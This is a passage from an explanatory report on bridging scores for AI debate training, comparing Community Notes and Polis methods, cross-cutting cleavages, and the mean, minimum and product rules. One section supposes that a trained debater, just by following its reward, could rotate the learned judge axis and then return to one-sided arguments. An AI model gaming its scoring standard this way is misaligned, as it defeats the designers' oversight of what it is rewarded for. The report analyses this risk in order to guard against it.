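The axis is the division that best explains the ratings collected, so it depends on what people were asked to rate. Suppose A and B favour higher taxes while C and D oppose them, and A and C favour more immigration while B and D oppose it. Each judge approves only of arguments for her own side. If the docket (the list of debates) has six arguments about tax and four about immigration, a single axis can explain only one of the two sets. Each unexplained argument adds 1 to the total squared error, because each of the four judges has an error of 0.5 (4 × 0.5² = 1).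 A tax axis leaves an error of 4 and an immigration axis leaves 6, so the model fits the tax axis, which puts A and B in the same group. With four tax arguments and six about immigration, the model fits the immigration axis, which puts A and B in rival groups even though neither has changed her views.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) provide some evidence of this on real data. They refitted the Community Notes model, with two factors instead of one, to 212.9 million ratings by about 1.07 million raters. When they resampled the notes 400 times, the direction of the main axis varied by only 0.14 degrees, but each resample had roughly the same mix of topics. When they fitted the model only to notes on eight selected topics, leaving out COVID-19 and Ukraine, the raters' positions on the main axis correlated at 0.63 with their positions in the full fit. The eight-topic fit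 also used far fewer ratings, so the change of topics may not explain all of the difference.

In Polis, the organiser strongly influences the mix of statements. Organisers in Gelauff's sample wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened. Across 112 conversations, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, and Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it forms the groups. Somebody building a panel of debate judges would have the same power by choosing the debates.

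The model also returns an axis when the judges have no consistent division. Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings among rater-note pairs, which destroyed any real pattern of agreement, and the fit still returned two dimensions that looked plausible. On ratings held back from the fit, however, those dimensions predicted no better than the intercepts alone. On real ratings, adding a single factor reduced the typical prediction error from 0.377 to 0.309 on the 0-to-1 scale. A designer should require a similar improvement on held-back verdicts before treating a learned division as a set of rival groups.

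### Do learned positions match people's politics?

Researchers often treat the Community Notes factor as a measure of ideology. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), for example, counts raters below −0.15 as left, those above 0.15 as right and the rest as neutral. It cites the Birdwatch paper for the claim that the factor closely follows political ideology. However, the party breakdown in the Birdwatch paper comes from surveys of Twitter users that excluded existing Birdwatch contributors. So the surveys show whether Democrats and Republicans liked the notes the algorithm chose, but not whether a contributor's factor matched her politics.

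In a more direct check, reported by Andreou and Sirivianos, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared the platform's factor with external ideological scales in 13 countries. They found that it aligns with left-right position and partly with hostility to elites, which suggests that the single number mixes at least two attitudes. Andreou and Sirivianos had no direct measure of anyone's ideology. They call their main axis left-right because notes about immigration, elections and climate spread out along it, while notes about scams and cryptocurrency are mostly near the middle.

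Survey researchers face a similar problem when they infer attitudes from answers to many policy questions. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) compares such estimates with people's own left-right placement within each country, because a pooled comparison would mix differences between people with differences between countries. Its estimates should diverge from self-placement where people's left-right labels no longer match their policy views. So a weak match with self-described ideology doesn't prove that learned positions are wrong.

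The check matters even more when the judges are language models. If a panel assigns political personas to several different models, the largest division in the verdicts could be between models that favor long, structured arguments and models that don't. The fit would return this division as its axis, and "bridging" would then mean appealing to both types of model rather than to both political sides. Comparing the learned positions with both the assigned personas and the underlying models would show which division the fit had found.

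### How many verdicts does each judge need?

The early Birdwatch data were sparse, and the median rater had given only eight ratings. Wojcik and colleagues dropped raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. They used only one factor, partly because adding a second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and replicate.

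Ten ratings are enough to include someone in the fit, but may not be enough to place her reliably. Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct peaks on the left-right axis only among people with at least 50 ratings, with no clear separation into two camps across all raters or among those with at least 20. The penalty terms pull people with little data towards zero, so a judge placed near the middle may be moderate or may have too few ratings.

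Debates take much longer to judge than notes. In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, 68 judges produced 896 analysed sessions, or about 13 each. The running example gives a rough idea of how well so few verdicts can identify a judge's group. In it, 75% of Left judges and 40% of Right judges approve of argument R. Suppose every argument has these approval rates, the designer knows them, and she assigns each judge to the group that makes that judge's verdicts more likely.

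| Verdicts per judge | Left judges in the wrong group | Right judges in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 26% | 18% |
| 20 | 4% | 6% |

With four verdicts from each judge and equal numbers of Left and Right judges, the gap between the groups on a new argument would appear to be only 56% of its true size, so P's gap would appear as 0.39 instead of 0.70. More divisive arguments would sort the judges faster, but a designer who wants bridging arguments is training the debater to stop making divisive ones.

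Learning the groups from verdicts can also make an argument look more divisive than it is. If the verdicts on an argument help determine the groups, judges who approved of it will tend to end up together. A designer can prevent this by leaving out those verdicts when grouping the judges who will score that argument.

Having people vote on short statements is a quicker way to place them. In Gelauff's sample, the median Polis participant cast 28 votes in a first session that lasted about four minutes. Judges could vote on a few dozen statements about the topic before hearing any debates, and the designer could use those votes to place the judges. Somebody would still have to choose the statements, as with an issue questionnaire, but nobody would have to decide in advance which answers go together.

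#### What biased raters do to the estimates

We can't tell from real ratings whether the model has recovered anyone's true position. So Truong, Wu and colleagues created artificial raters and notes whose true leniency, helpfulness and bias they knew (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025). They generated ratings using the model's own assumptions, ran the open-source algorithm on them, and compared the algorithm's decisions with the ones it would have made with perfect information.

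In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the uneven participation seen on X. There, the algorithm withheld around 40% of helpful notes even when the raters were honest and unpolarised. Missing ratings may not explain the whole change, because the two set-ups also differed in how much the notes varied in helpfulness. Still, raters in the main simulations gave about 171 ratings each on average, far more than most debate judges would.

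Honest bias made the results worse. When raters differed greatly in leniency, the algorithm withheld more than 80% of helpful notes. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. Both kinds of error also increased when people mostly rated notes from their own side. Truong and colleagues also found that a dishonest minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

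A debate panel could avoid some of these problems. On X, people choose what to rate, and the most active 10% cast 61.5% of the ratings in Andreou and Sirivianos's data. A designer who pays judges can assign debates at random and give everyone the same number. Comparing the two debaters also removes differences in leniency. If a judge rates both sides and the reward is one rating minus the other, the model's prediction for that difference is

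(μ + iᵤ + i₁ + fᵤf₁) − (μ + iᵤ + i₂ + fᵤf₂) = (i₁ − i₂) + fᵤ(f₁ − f₂)

where 1 and 2 are the two debaters' arguments. The judge's leniency, iᵤ, cancels out. This doesn't rescue the verdicts of a judge who approves of everything, because her difference is always zero and says nothing about either argument. A forced choice would at least make her express a preference.

The simulations can't establish how well any of this would work for debates about values. They assume that each note has a true level of helpfulness and that one number captures each person's bias, and both assumptions favor a one-factor model.

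### Scores that change after the fact

Even a score based on many ratings can change as more arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes with about 35 million ratings in total. The algorithm displayed 43,782 of them at some point, and 30.2% of these later lost their helpful status and were no longer shown.

To see why, the researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 39.3% overall once a note was displayed, with a rise of 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that lasted. They also used past ratings to identify people whose views were similar or opposed to the note author's. Once the note was public, raters with similar views became more favourable and those with opposed views became less so, and both shifts were larger for notes that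 later disappeared.

Chuai and colleagues then reran the algorithm without the ratings that opposed raters had given after the notes were displayed. The estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared rose, and the researchers conclude that polarised voting, more than poor quality, explains why they disappeared. This is plausible, but the rerun is weak evidence for it. A score meant to detect agreement across camps should fall when one camp objects, so removing the objections would normally raise it whether or not they were fair. The researchers also say that their data can't separate personal bias from partisan disagreement or coordinated voting.

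Scores that change later are a problem for training, because a debater usually receives its reward soon after the debate, and what it learned is hard to undo if later verdicts reverse the result. A designer could delay the reward until a fixed number of assigned judges had voted, and hide the running score from them to prevent a display effect like the one on X. But refitting the model would still change old scores, because it estimates all the judges and arguments together. New verdicts in one debate can shift a judge's estimated position, which changes how her vote affects the score in another.

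### When the debater supplies the arguments

On X, thousands of people write the notes that determine the axis, and none of them is trained on the algorithm's score. In debate training, the judges' reactions to the debaters' arguments define the groups, and the groups determine the debaters' rewards, so the debaters influence the standard used to score them.

In the four-judge example, most of the debater's arguments at first divide A and B from C and D, as argument 1 does. A score that rewards agreement across the axis gives these arguments little credit, so the debater makes fewer of them. The debater might then start relying on statements from official agencies, which A and C trust and B and D don't. This is realistic, because Andreou and Sirivianos think trust in institutions is a second line of division among Community Notes raters. The new arguments look balanced on the existing axis,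 since each camp contains one judge who likes them.

If the designer refits the model after such arguments have become the majority, the axis turns, putting A and C on one side and B and D on the other. Argument 1, which only A and B approved of, used to have approval shares of 1 and 0. It now has 0.5 on each side, though no judge has changed their opinion of it. Any score that penalises a gap in approval between the groups therefore stops penalising argument 1, and the debater can go back to the one-sided arguments it had given up.

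The debater can cause this without planning to, just by following the reward, avoiding the division that the score currently measures, and leaving some other division as the largest in the data. The opponent wouldn't necessarily keep the axis in place, because in self-play it is a copy of the same model and its arguments would change too. No experiment has tested how quickly a trained debater would move an axis, or whether real judges are divided cleanly enough for the axis to turn as sharply as in this example.

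The obvious precaution is to estimate the judges' positions using arguments or statements that the debater didn't write, then freeze those positions during training, so that the model estimates only the intercept and factor of each new argument. In a similar test, Andreou and Sirivianos learned raters' positions from eight topics and froze them before predicting ratings on COVID-19 and Ukraine. The frozen positions on the main axis reduced prediction error by about 13% for COVID-19 and 8% for Ukraine, compared with using intercepts alone. Positions learned on one set of topics can therefore help predict ratings on others, though the researchers still needed ratings from the new topic to place each note.

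Freezing the positions also keeps the score from reflecting a new division that matters to the judges. A designer could refit the positions at intervals, without using the results for rewards, and compare them with the frozen ones. If the two sets differed, somebody would have to read the arguments that caused the difference and decide whether the judges had found a real disagreement or the debater had found a way around the old division.

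## What changes when several divisions are counted at once?

A score that divides judges only into Left and Right treats everyone on the same side alike. But two left-wing judges may disagree about religion, and a rural conservative may have more in common with a left-wing neighbour than with a conservative in the capital. Counting several divisions at once can reveal objections that a left-right score would hide. It also spreads the same judges over more groups, which makes each group's approval share less reliable, and someone has to decide which groups to count.

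### Cross-cutting and reinforcing cleavages

Two cleavages reinforce each other when a person's side on one predicts her side on the other, and cross-cut when it does not predict it at all. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway 2011) illustrates the difference with two imaginary societies. In both, half the people are Blue and half are Green, and half follow the Alpha religion and half the Beta. On Saturn, every Blue is an Alpha and every Green is a Beta, so there are only two groups. On Jupiter, each colour divides evenly between the religions, so there are four.

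Selway describes a measure of this that the political scientists Rae and Taylor proposed in 1970. It is the share of all possible pairs of people who belong to the same group on one cleavage but to different groups on the other. The share is zero on Saturn and one half on Jupiter. A designer could calculate it for a panel of judges before any debate takes place.

On Saturn, an argument that wins over both Blues and Greens must also have won over both religions, but this isn't necessarily true on Jupiter. Suppose a panel is judging a debate about public money for religious schools, and it has equal numbers of religious and secular judges on the Left and on the Right. The approval shares below are invented.

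| Argument | Religious Left | Secular Left | Religious Right | Secular Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| T | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Argument S gets 0.55 on the Left and 0.55 on the Right, so a left-right score would count it as bridging even though only a quarter of secular judges approve. If the cleavages reinforced each other, with every secular judge on the Left and every religious judge on the Right, the same reactions would give 0.25 on the Left and 0.85 on the Right, and the split would be obvious. Argument T is harder to catch because it gets 0.55 from the Left, the Right, religious judges and secular judges, while only 30% of the secular Left and 30% of the religious Right approve. Such exact cancellation would be rare, but partial cancellation need not be.

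Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, trace European party politics to four cleavages: the central state against minorities in the provinces, the state against the church, landowners against industrialists, and employers against workers. They argue that only a few conflicts polarise any one country, and that their order of importance varies between countries and over time. Religion often cut across class, since many churchgoing workers stayed loyal to parties that defended the churches. Dividing judges only into workers and employers would have grouped those workers with anticlerical socialists, who probably disagreed with them about church schools.

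Survey data suggest that the problem is widespread. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* combines 1,299 survey questions to place 1.14 million people on four scales: social liberalism, economic left-right, commitment to democracy and hostility to elites. In the median country, people's social and economic positions are practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.015. In the United States the correlation is 0.70, the highest of any country tested, so a left-right score is most likely to look adequate when researchers test it on American judges.

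Of the 81 countries with data on all four scales, 39 are most divided over democracy or elites, and a left-right scale would miss those divisions. Iraq is among the least divided countries on social and economic questions, at the 14th and 15th percentiles, but it is at the 79th on democracy and the 93rd on elites. The economic scale is the weakest of the four because many countries have only one question about redistribution. Poor measurement pulls correlations towards zero, so the true link between social and economic views may be somewhat stronger than the median correlation suggests.

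### Three ways to count them

Suppose a designer wants to count politics, religion and whether judges live in a city or the countryside, and has 160 judges who divide evenly on all three.

She could list each division's groups separately. This gives six groups of 80, with every judge in three of them. She would then catch argument S, because the secular group's share is 0.25, but she would miss argument T.

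She could instead form every intersection, such as "secular, rural, Left". Three two-way divisions make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells of 20 judges each, and these would expose T as well. But a fourth two-way division would make 16 cells, and splitting the original eight by four age bands instead would make 32. Fair-ranking researchers face a similar choice, and *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025) reports that most existing methods consider only one protected attribute at a time.

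Or she could fit more than one latent factor to the judges' verdicts. With one axis for politics and another for religion, the model can represent S's approval as 0.55 on average, 0.30 higher among religious judges and 0.30 lower among secular ones. T would need a third axis that puts the religious Left and the secular Right at the same end.

Extra factors need a lot of data. Community Notes uses only one factor to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Chuai and colleagues used 200 to show in detail which raters resembled each other. Their model estimated about 156 million factor values from 34.6 million ratings, without the usual penalties on large values. It reproduced those ratings very well, as expected with so many adjustable values. They were describing past ratings, so overfitting mattered less to them than it would to someone scoring new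 arguments. The judges in the COVID-19 debate experiment gave about 13 verdicts each, which would probably support one or two factors at most.

### What more groups cost in noise

Many designs that count several groups use the minimum rule, which scores an argument by its lowest approval share in any group. Small samples are a bigger problem for this rule than for an average. Even if the true approval share is the same in every group, chance will make some measured shares too high and others too low, so the lowest one tends to be too low.

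Suppose every group truly approves of an argument at a rate of 0.60 and has 20 judges. The standard deviation of each observed share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, the expected lowest is

0.60 − 0.11*c*

where *c* is how far below average the lowest of several random draws tends to fall, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two groups, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

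| Number of separate groups | Expected lowest share, 20 judges per group | Expected lowest share, 160 judges in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for a designer with a fixed budget, because each new division creates more groups and makes them smaller. Overlapping groups do much better. With the same 160 judges, the lowest of the six separately listed groups would average about 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the lowest of the eight intersections.

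Some arguments lose more than others, so the ranking can change. Suppose one argument has a true approval rate of 0.70 in seven groups and 0.50 in the eighth, while another has 0.60 in all eight. The second has the higher true minimum. With 20 judges per group, however, its expected lowest observed share is only 0.44, compared with 0.47 for the first. This happens because any of the second argument's eight groups might fall low by chance, while few of the first argument's seven high-approval groups are likely to. Training over thousands of debates wouldn't correct this, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent bias.

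*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) analyses a closely related problem in tests of whether an AI model works equally well for different groups. It shows that common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest, exaggerate those differences. The measured variance across groups is too high, on average, by exactly the average sampling variance. In the example with 20 judges per group, groups that agree perfectly would therefore appear to differ with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

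Their correction subtracts the variance due to sampling. In a real income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction. They also warn against dropping small groups to reduce noise, since this can further marginalise already marginalised people. In the same dataset, many groups formed by combining race with ten-year age bands have only one member.

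#### Pooling, and what it gives up

A designer can also reduce the noise by pooling, which moves each group's share towards the average for the whole panel. One standard formula is

estimate = *w* × group's share + (1 − *w*) × panel average, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true shares, and σ is the sampling error of the group's observed share. Suppose τ is 0.10 and the panel average is 0.60. For a group of 20 judges, *w* is about 0.45, so an observed share of 0.40 becomes 0.51. This adjustment is sensible if the low share was mostly due to chance.

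But the formula treats a low share the same way whether it reflects bad luck or a real objection. In a group of five, *w* falls to 0.17. If only one of the five approves, the group's share is 0.20, but the estimate after pooling is 0.53. So a small minority could reject an argument almost unanimously and hardly change the score.

Pooling along each division separately loses less information. The designer estimates an overall level of approval and one adjustment each for politics, religion and place, then adds them up for every cell. This takes four numbers instead of eight and would still show that secular judges dislike argument S. It would miss the pattern in argument T, which is the kind of case intersections were formed to catch.

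### The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, had to deal with most of these problems in practice. From April to July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society peacebuilders, to find positions that Israelis and Palestinians in the network shared during the violence that followed the attacks of 7 October 2023. More than 100 peacebuilders answered prompts and voted on each other's answers in online dialogues, rather than holding debates.

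The organisers defined three groups in advance: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They made the last a separate group because its members may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians. Each group first held its own dialogue about its values, its hopes for the future and its "red lines", meaning conduct that would make further dialogue impossible. The organisers shared the results with the other groups to build trust, then held a joint dialogue with about 120 people.

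Nobody could vote on every answer, so an algorithm predicted the missing votes from the existing ones, which is another form of pooling. To find common ground, the organisers then scored each statement by its lowest agreement share in any demographic group. There were many groups, by age, gender, religiosity and so on, so a single low and possibly mistaken prediction for one subgroup would rule out a statement that bridged the most important division. To reduce that risk, they also fitted the Community Notes model and looked for statements with a high intercept and a factor near zero. A statement could qualify under either method.

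Language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the chosen statements into a shorter list. Language experts and representatives of all sides reviewed the wording. Everyone then voted on every statement, so no votes had to be predicted. For this final vote, the organisers reported each statement's lowest agreement share among the three main groups only. They also asked participants to rank the statements and gave each group's rankings equal weight.

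All five demands to world leaders had at least 90% agreement in each group. Participants ranked a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first, and it had at least 92% agreement in each group. All five messages to people in the region had at least 84% agreement in each group. The message with 84% called for an end to the occupation and the expansion of settlements, while a much more general message, to condemn violence and promote human dignity, had 93%.

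Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, and it had no control group, so we can't tell whether the scoring method, the language models or the earlier dialogues contributed most to the agreement, or whether the participants would have endorsed these statements anyway. The participants were also self-selected peacebuilders, who were probably more willing to agree than other Israelis and Palestinians. Still, the results show that statements with a high lowest-group score can include specific political demands, at least among people who already want to cooperate.

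### Who decides which groups count?

In the peacebuilders' project, the organisers chose the groups, and people from all sides reviewed the prompts, statements and results. The organisers looked for demographic divisions that were likely to matter, but limited the data they collected to protect anonymity, because a narrow enough combination of traits can identify a person.

A group gains influence over the score when the designer recognises it. Five judges on a panel of 100 control 5% of raw approval. If the designer recognises them as a third group, they control a third of an equal-weight mean, and under the minimum rule they can determine the whole score.

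A large camp can also gain by being counted twice. In the running example, argument R beats P on the equal-weight mean by 0.575 to 0.55. If the designer splits the Left into socialists and liberals who react identically, the Left's approval counts twice, and P wins by 0.67 to 0.63. The minimum rule is less sensitive to this because two identical groups have the same true share, although splitting them still adds noise.

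The minimum rule is more vulnerable to an extreme group that dislikes nearly everything. In the running example, Q has the highest minimum when only Left and Right count. If we add a group in which 10% approve of P, 5% of R and 2% of Q, P has the highest minimum instead, and the other judges' opinions no longer affect the result.

Leaving small groups out is also risky. Ovadya and Thorburn note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. If that minority is a small part of both camps, an argument made at its expense could win high approval from each, because the minority's objections would barely lower either camp's approval. Ovadya and Thorburn also note that bridging some divides may worsen others, and that many people would object to bridging with groups that disregard human rights. They suggest that designers may need extra constraints on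 which kinds of bridging to encourage, but they don't offer a rule for choosing the groups.

A designer can check whether a stipulated division helps predict held-back verdicts, just as with learned divisions. Many familiar categories might fail this test. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* finds that age, gender, education, income, religion and urban residence are only weakly associated with political attitudes, in directions that vary between countries. A division that doesn't predict disagreement only adds noise to the minimum.

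A small minority could fail the same test only because the panel has too few of its members. It would then be better to recruit more of them than to drop the group, particularly if the policy under debate would affect them directly. Extreme groups need more caution when they are defined only by a position on the disputed question, since anyone can define a group as "people who reject every compromise". A designer could report such a group's approval separately without letting it affect the reward. Whatever rule she uses, she should fix the list of groups before the debates begin, because otherwise she could choose the groups that make her preferred argument win.

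### More groups, vaguer claims

Each added group makes it more likely that at least one group will have a reason to object to a specific claim. Suppose a specific claim gets 0.70 approval from any group without such an objection and 0.40 from any group with one, and each group has a one-in-five chance of objecting. A vague claim gets 0.55 from every group. With two groups, the specific claim's expected minimum approval across groups is 0.59, which beats the vague claim. With four groups it falls to 0.52, and with eight to 0.45. A debater would therefore switch to the vague claim as the designer added groups, even without any sampling noise.

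This is an inference from invented numbers, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether more groups make debaters vaguer. But Konya and colleagues observe that people with diverse views usually agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. They suggest combining bridging scores with an automated measure of how concrete a statement is.

The assigned question already limits how vague a debater can be. A debater defending a 20% rise in immigration can't replace that position with "immigration should be fair", though it can spend most of its time on remarks like that, and its opponent has a reason to point this out. To strengthen these limits, a designer could ask judges to rate substance separately, such as whether the argument addressed the strongest objection to the proposal, and give no reward for approval when most judges say it didn't. Judges may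 be too generous to arguments they like, so it would be sensible to compare their substance ratings with those of judges who disapproved of the argument.

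## What do the minimum and the product across groups reward?

Once the designer has chosen the groups, each argument has one approval share per group, but training needs a single number. Three simple rules can combine the shares. The equal-weight mean averages them, the minimum rule takes the lowest, and the product rule multiplies them. None of these rules depends on the size of the groups.

Konya and colleagues wanted this property for the peacebuilders' dialogues because they expected unequal numbers from each side and didn't want to turn anyone away. Besides the minimum, they used a form of the mean to combine participants' rankings. A statement earned one point for each participant who ranked it first, half a point for each who ranked it second, a third for each who ranked it third, and so on. They averaged these points within each group, then averaged the groups' scores.

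In the running example, the three rules produce three different rankings.

| Argument | Left approval share | Right approval share | Equal-weight mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | **0.50** | 0.26 |
| R | 0.75 | 0.40 | **0.575** | 0.40 | **0.30** |

The mean ranks the three arguments R, P, Q. The minimum puts Q first, then R and P. Like the mean, the product puts R first, but it moves P, the most one-sided argument, from second place to last.

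### Three ideas of welfare

Economists face the same choice when they compare policies by how well off each person would be. Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, so a large enough gain for one person can make up for another's loss. The philosopher John Rawls argued that social inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, and economists turned this into a rule of maximising the welfare of the worst-off. For bargaining, the mathematician John Nash proposed the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Economists call the product of everyone's welfare "Nash welfare".

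The analogy with debate is fairly loose, because Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and people's prospects in life. A Right judge who dislikes an argument isn't badly off in that sense, so someone can accept Rawls's theory of justice and still reject the minimum rule for debates.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, put the three ideas on a single scale. They treat a group's approval share as its welfare. If two groups have approval shares a₁ and a₂ and make up fractions *w* and 1 − *w* of the panel, the score is

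Mₚ = (*w*a₁ᵖ + (1 − *w*)a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

The designer chooses *p*. At *p* = 1 the score is raw approval, or the equal-weight mean if *w* is one half. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the lower share. As *p* approaches 0, the score approaches a₁ʷa₂¹⁻ʷ. For equally weighted groups, this is the square root of the product, so it ranks arguments in the same order as the product does. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the minimum. Blair and colleagues leave out values above 1 because such values would reward an uneven split.

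With equal weights, R wins for every *p* from 1 down to about −1.5, and Q wins below that. So Q is the best of the three arguments only if the designer gives the less favourable group a very high priority, higher than it gets under the product rule.

### How Polis calculates the product

Polis uses the product rule to find statements that all of its opinion groups tend to support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the software doesn't use the raw shares. It adds 1 to the number of people in each group who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, divides the first by the second, and multiplies the results across groups:

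score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × …

A₁ is the number of agreements in the first group and N₁ is its number of votes. The added 1 and 2 prevent division by zero and make a group with no votes count as 1/2. They also keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. For argument R, 15 of the 20 Left judges and 8 of the 20 Right judges approve, so the score is 16/22 × 9/22, or 0.298, compared with 0.30 without the added numbers.

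According to the Computational Democracy Project, even one small group can keep a statement from scoring highly if its members are united against it. Because of the smoothing, this effect is weaker when the group is smaller. Suppose two groups of 50 unanimously approve of a statement, and a third group unanimously rejects it. If the third group also has 50 members, the score is about 0.02. With five members it is 0.14, and with one member it is 0.32. A statement with 75% approval in all three groups would score roughly 0.42, so it would rank above the first statement even if the third group had only one member.

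The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. An argument that 70% of every group approves of scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Polis chooses the number of groups separately for each conversation, which is fine when it only ranks statements within that conversation. In training, however, a debater with 70% approval in every group would receive about a third as much reward with five groups as with two. Taking the square root for two groups, the cube root for three and so on would put the scores on the same scale without changing the ranking within any one debate.

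### What one more point is worth

The rules differ most in which changes to an argument they reward. The calculations below are derived from the invented example, and nobody has tested them on trained debaters.

The equal-weight mean rewards one more percentage point of approval equally in either group. The minimum rule gives a debater using argument R a full point for each point of approval gained on the Right and nothing for a gain on the Left. The product rule adds 0.75 × 0.01 to the score for an extra point on the Right and 0.40 × 0.01 for one on the Left, so the Right point is worth 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9, times as much. This ratio is 4.5 for P and close to 1 for Q, so the extra weight on the less favourable group shrinks as the gap between the groups closes.

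Two possible rewrites of R show where these incentives lead.

| Version of R | Left | Right | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.300 |
| Lose 30 points on the Left, gain 1 on the Right | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.430 | 0.41 | 0.185 |
| Gain 3 points on the Left, lose 1 on the Right | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.585 | 0.39 | 0.304 |

The minimum rule favours the first rewrite, although that rewrite loses the approval of nearly a third of Left judges and gains the approval of only one Right judge in a hundred. The mean and the product both favour the second. A debater trained on the minimum has no reason to protect approval in the group that approves more until the two groups' shares are equal. After that, it has to gain approval in both groups at once to raise its score.

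The minimum also wastes verdicts. As long as the Left share of R is well above the Right share, small changes in what Left judges think have no effect on the reward. The designer pays for their verdicts, but the debater learns nothing from them. (With many groups there is the further problem that the lowest measured share tends to be too low by chance.)

#### Groups that approve of little

Under the minimum rule every group has a veto, since an argument can't score higher than its approval share in the most hostile group. The product can't exceed the lowest share either, but it also depends on the other groups' shares. If we add a third group in which 10% of judges approve of each argument, the minimum gives P, Q and R the same score of 0.10. Under the product rule, all three scores are multiplied by 0.10, so the ranking is still R, Q, P.

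The same arithmetic helps when some groups approve of arguments more readily than others. Suppose Left judges become half as generous, so their shares for P, Q and R fall to 0.45, 0.26 and 0.375. The product ranking stays the same, but the minimum now ranks R first instead of Q, even though the Left's relative opinion of the three arguments hasn't changed.

But the product does not protect against an extreme group that favours some arguments over others. In the previous section's example, 10% of the extreme group approved of P, 5% of R and 2% of Q. P wins under the minimum, and also under the product, where it scores 0.018 to R's 0.015. If a group unanimously rejects every argument, both rules give every argument zero, and the debater has nothing to learn from. Polis's smoothing avoids this for the product.

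#### Groups of different sizes

When groups differ in size, the minimum and the product can also favour different splits of the same number of approvals. Blair and colleagues consider 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, of whom 60 approve of a proposal. The minimum is highest when 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one approve, because the share is then 60% in both. The product is highest when 30 people in each group approve, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one. The product is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 when 60% of each group approves.

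This is because, for fixed group sizes, the product rises with the number of possible pairs of approvers with one from each group. There are 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs in the second case and 42 × 18 = 756 in the first. If each judge were equally hard to persuade, a debater trained on the product would try to win equal numbers from the two groups, and so a larger share of the smaller group. A designer can avoid this by recruiting groups of equal size.

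Blair and colleagues object to existing scores mainly because they rely on one fixed set of groups. They propose dividing voters by whether they approve of one alternative, scoring the other alternatives on that division, then repeating this for every alternative and averaging the scores. On approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election, this method ranked François Bayrou first when it used the minimum to score each division. Bayrou was a centrist whom 47% of voters approved of, and the Polis method ranked him eleventh of twelve. The two methods used different groups as well as different formulas, but the researchers blame his low ranking on the groups that Polis's clustering happened to find.

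For debates, a designer could divide the judges several times, each time by their verdicts on a different reference argument, and average the minimum group scores from those divisions. The score would depend less on any one division, but each group's veto would be weaker. An argument with a very low minimum in one division could still score well if its minimums in all the others were high.

### Do the differences show up in real consultations?

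The minimum and the product may rarely disagree about statements that people write themselves. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) studied votes from four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, each with two main opinion groups. They scored statements by the minimum and report that it closely tracks the product.

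This is reassuring for somebody choosing among existing statements. It is weaker evidence about debate training, where two rules that agree on almost every statement in a consultation can still lead a debater to different arguments. Participants wrote those statements to express their own views, whereas a debater rewarded by the minimum would keep adjusting its arguments to raise the minimum, and could end up with rewrites like the one that gave up 30 points on the Left.

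Dong and colleagues mainly asked whether vague statements bridge divides. The same worry applies to debaters who have to satisfy several groups, since they might resort to vagueness. The researchers used language models to invent specific cases and to play people with different outlooks, then asked whether each statement permitted or prohibited each case. A statement counted as ambiguous if the answers were split. More ambiguous statements did not score significantly higher on the minimum across groups in any of the four conversations.

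That is some evidence that a minimum rule doesn't inevitably reward vagueness, though it is only a correlation. The ambiguity scores also came from simulated people. The researchers compared simulated and human scores only on a set of 20 university speech policies, where the correlation was a moderate 0.48.

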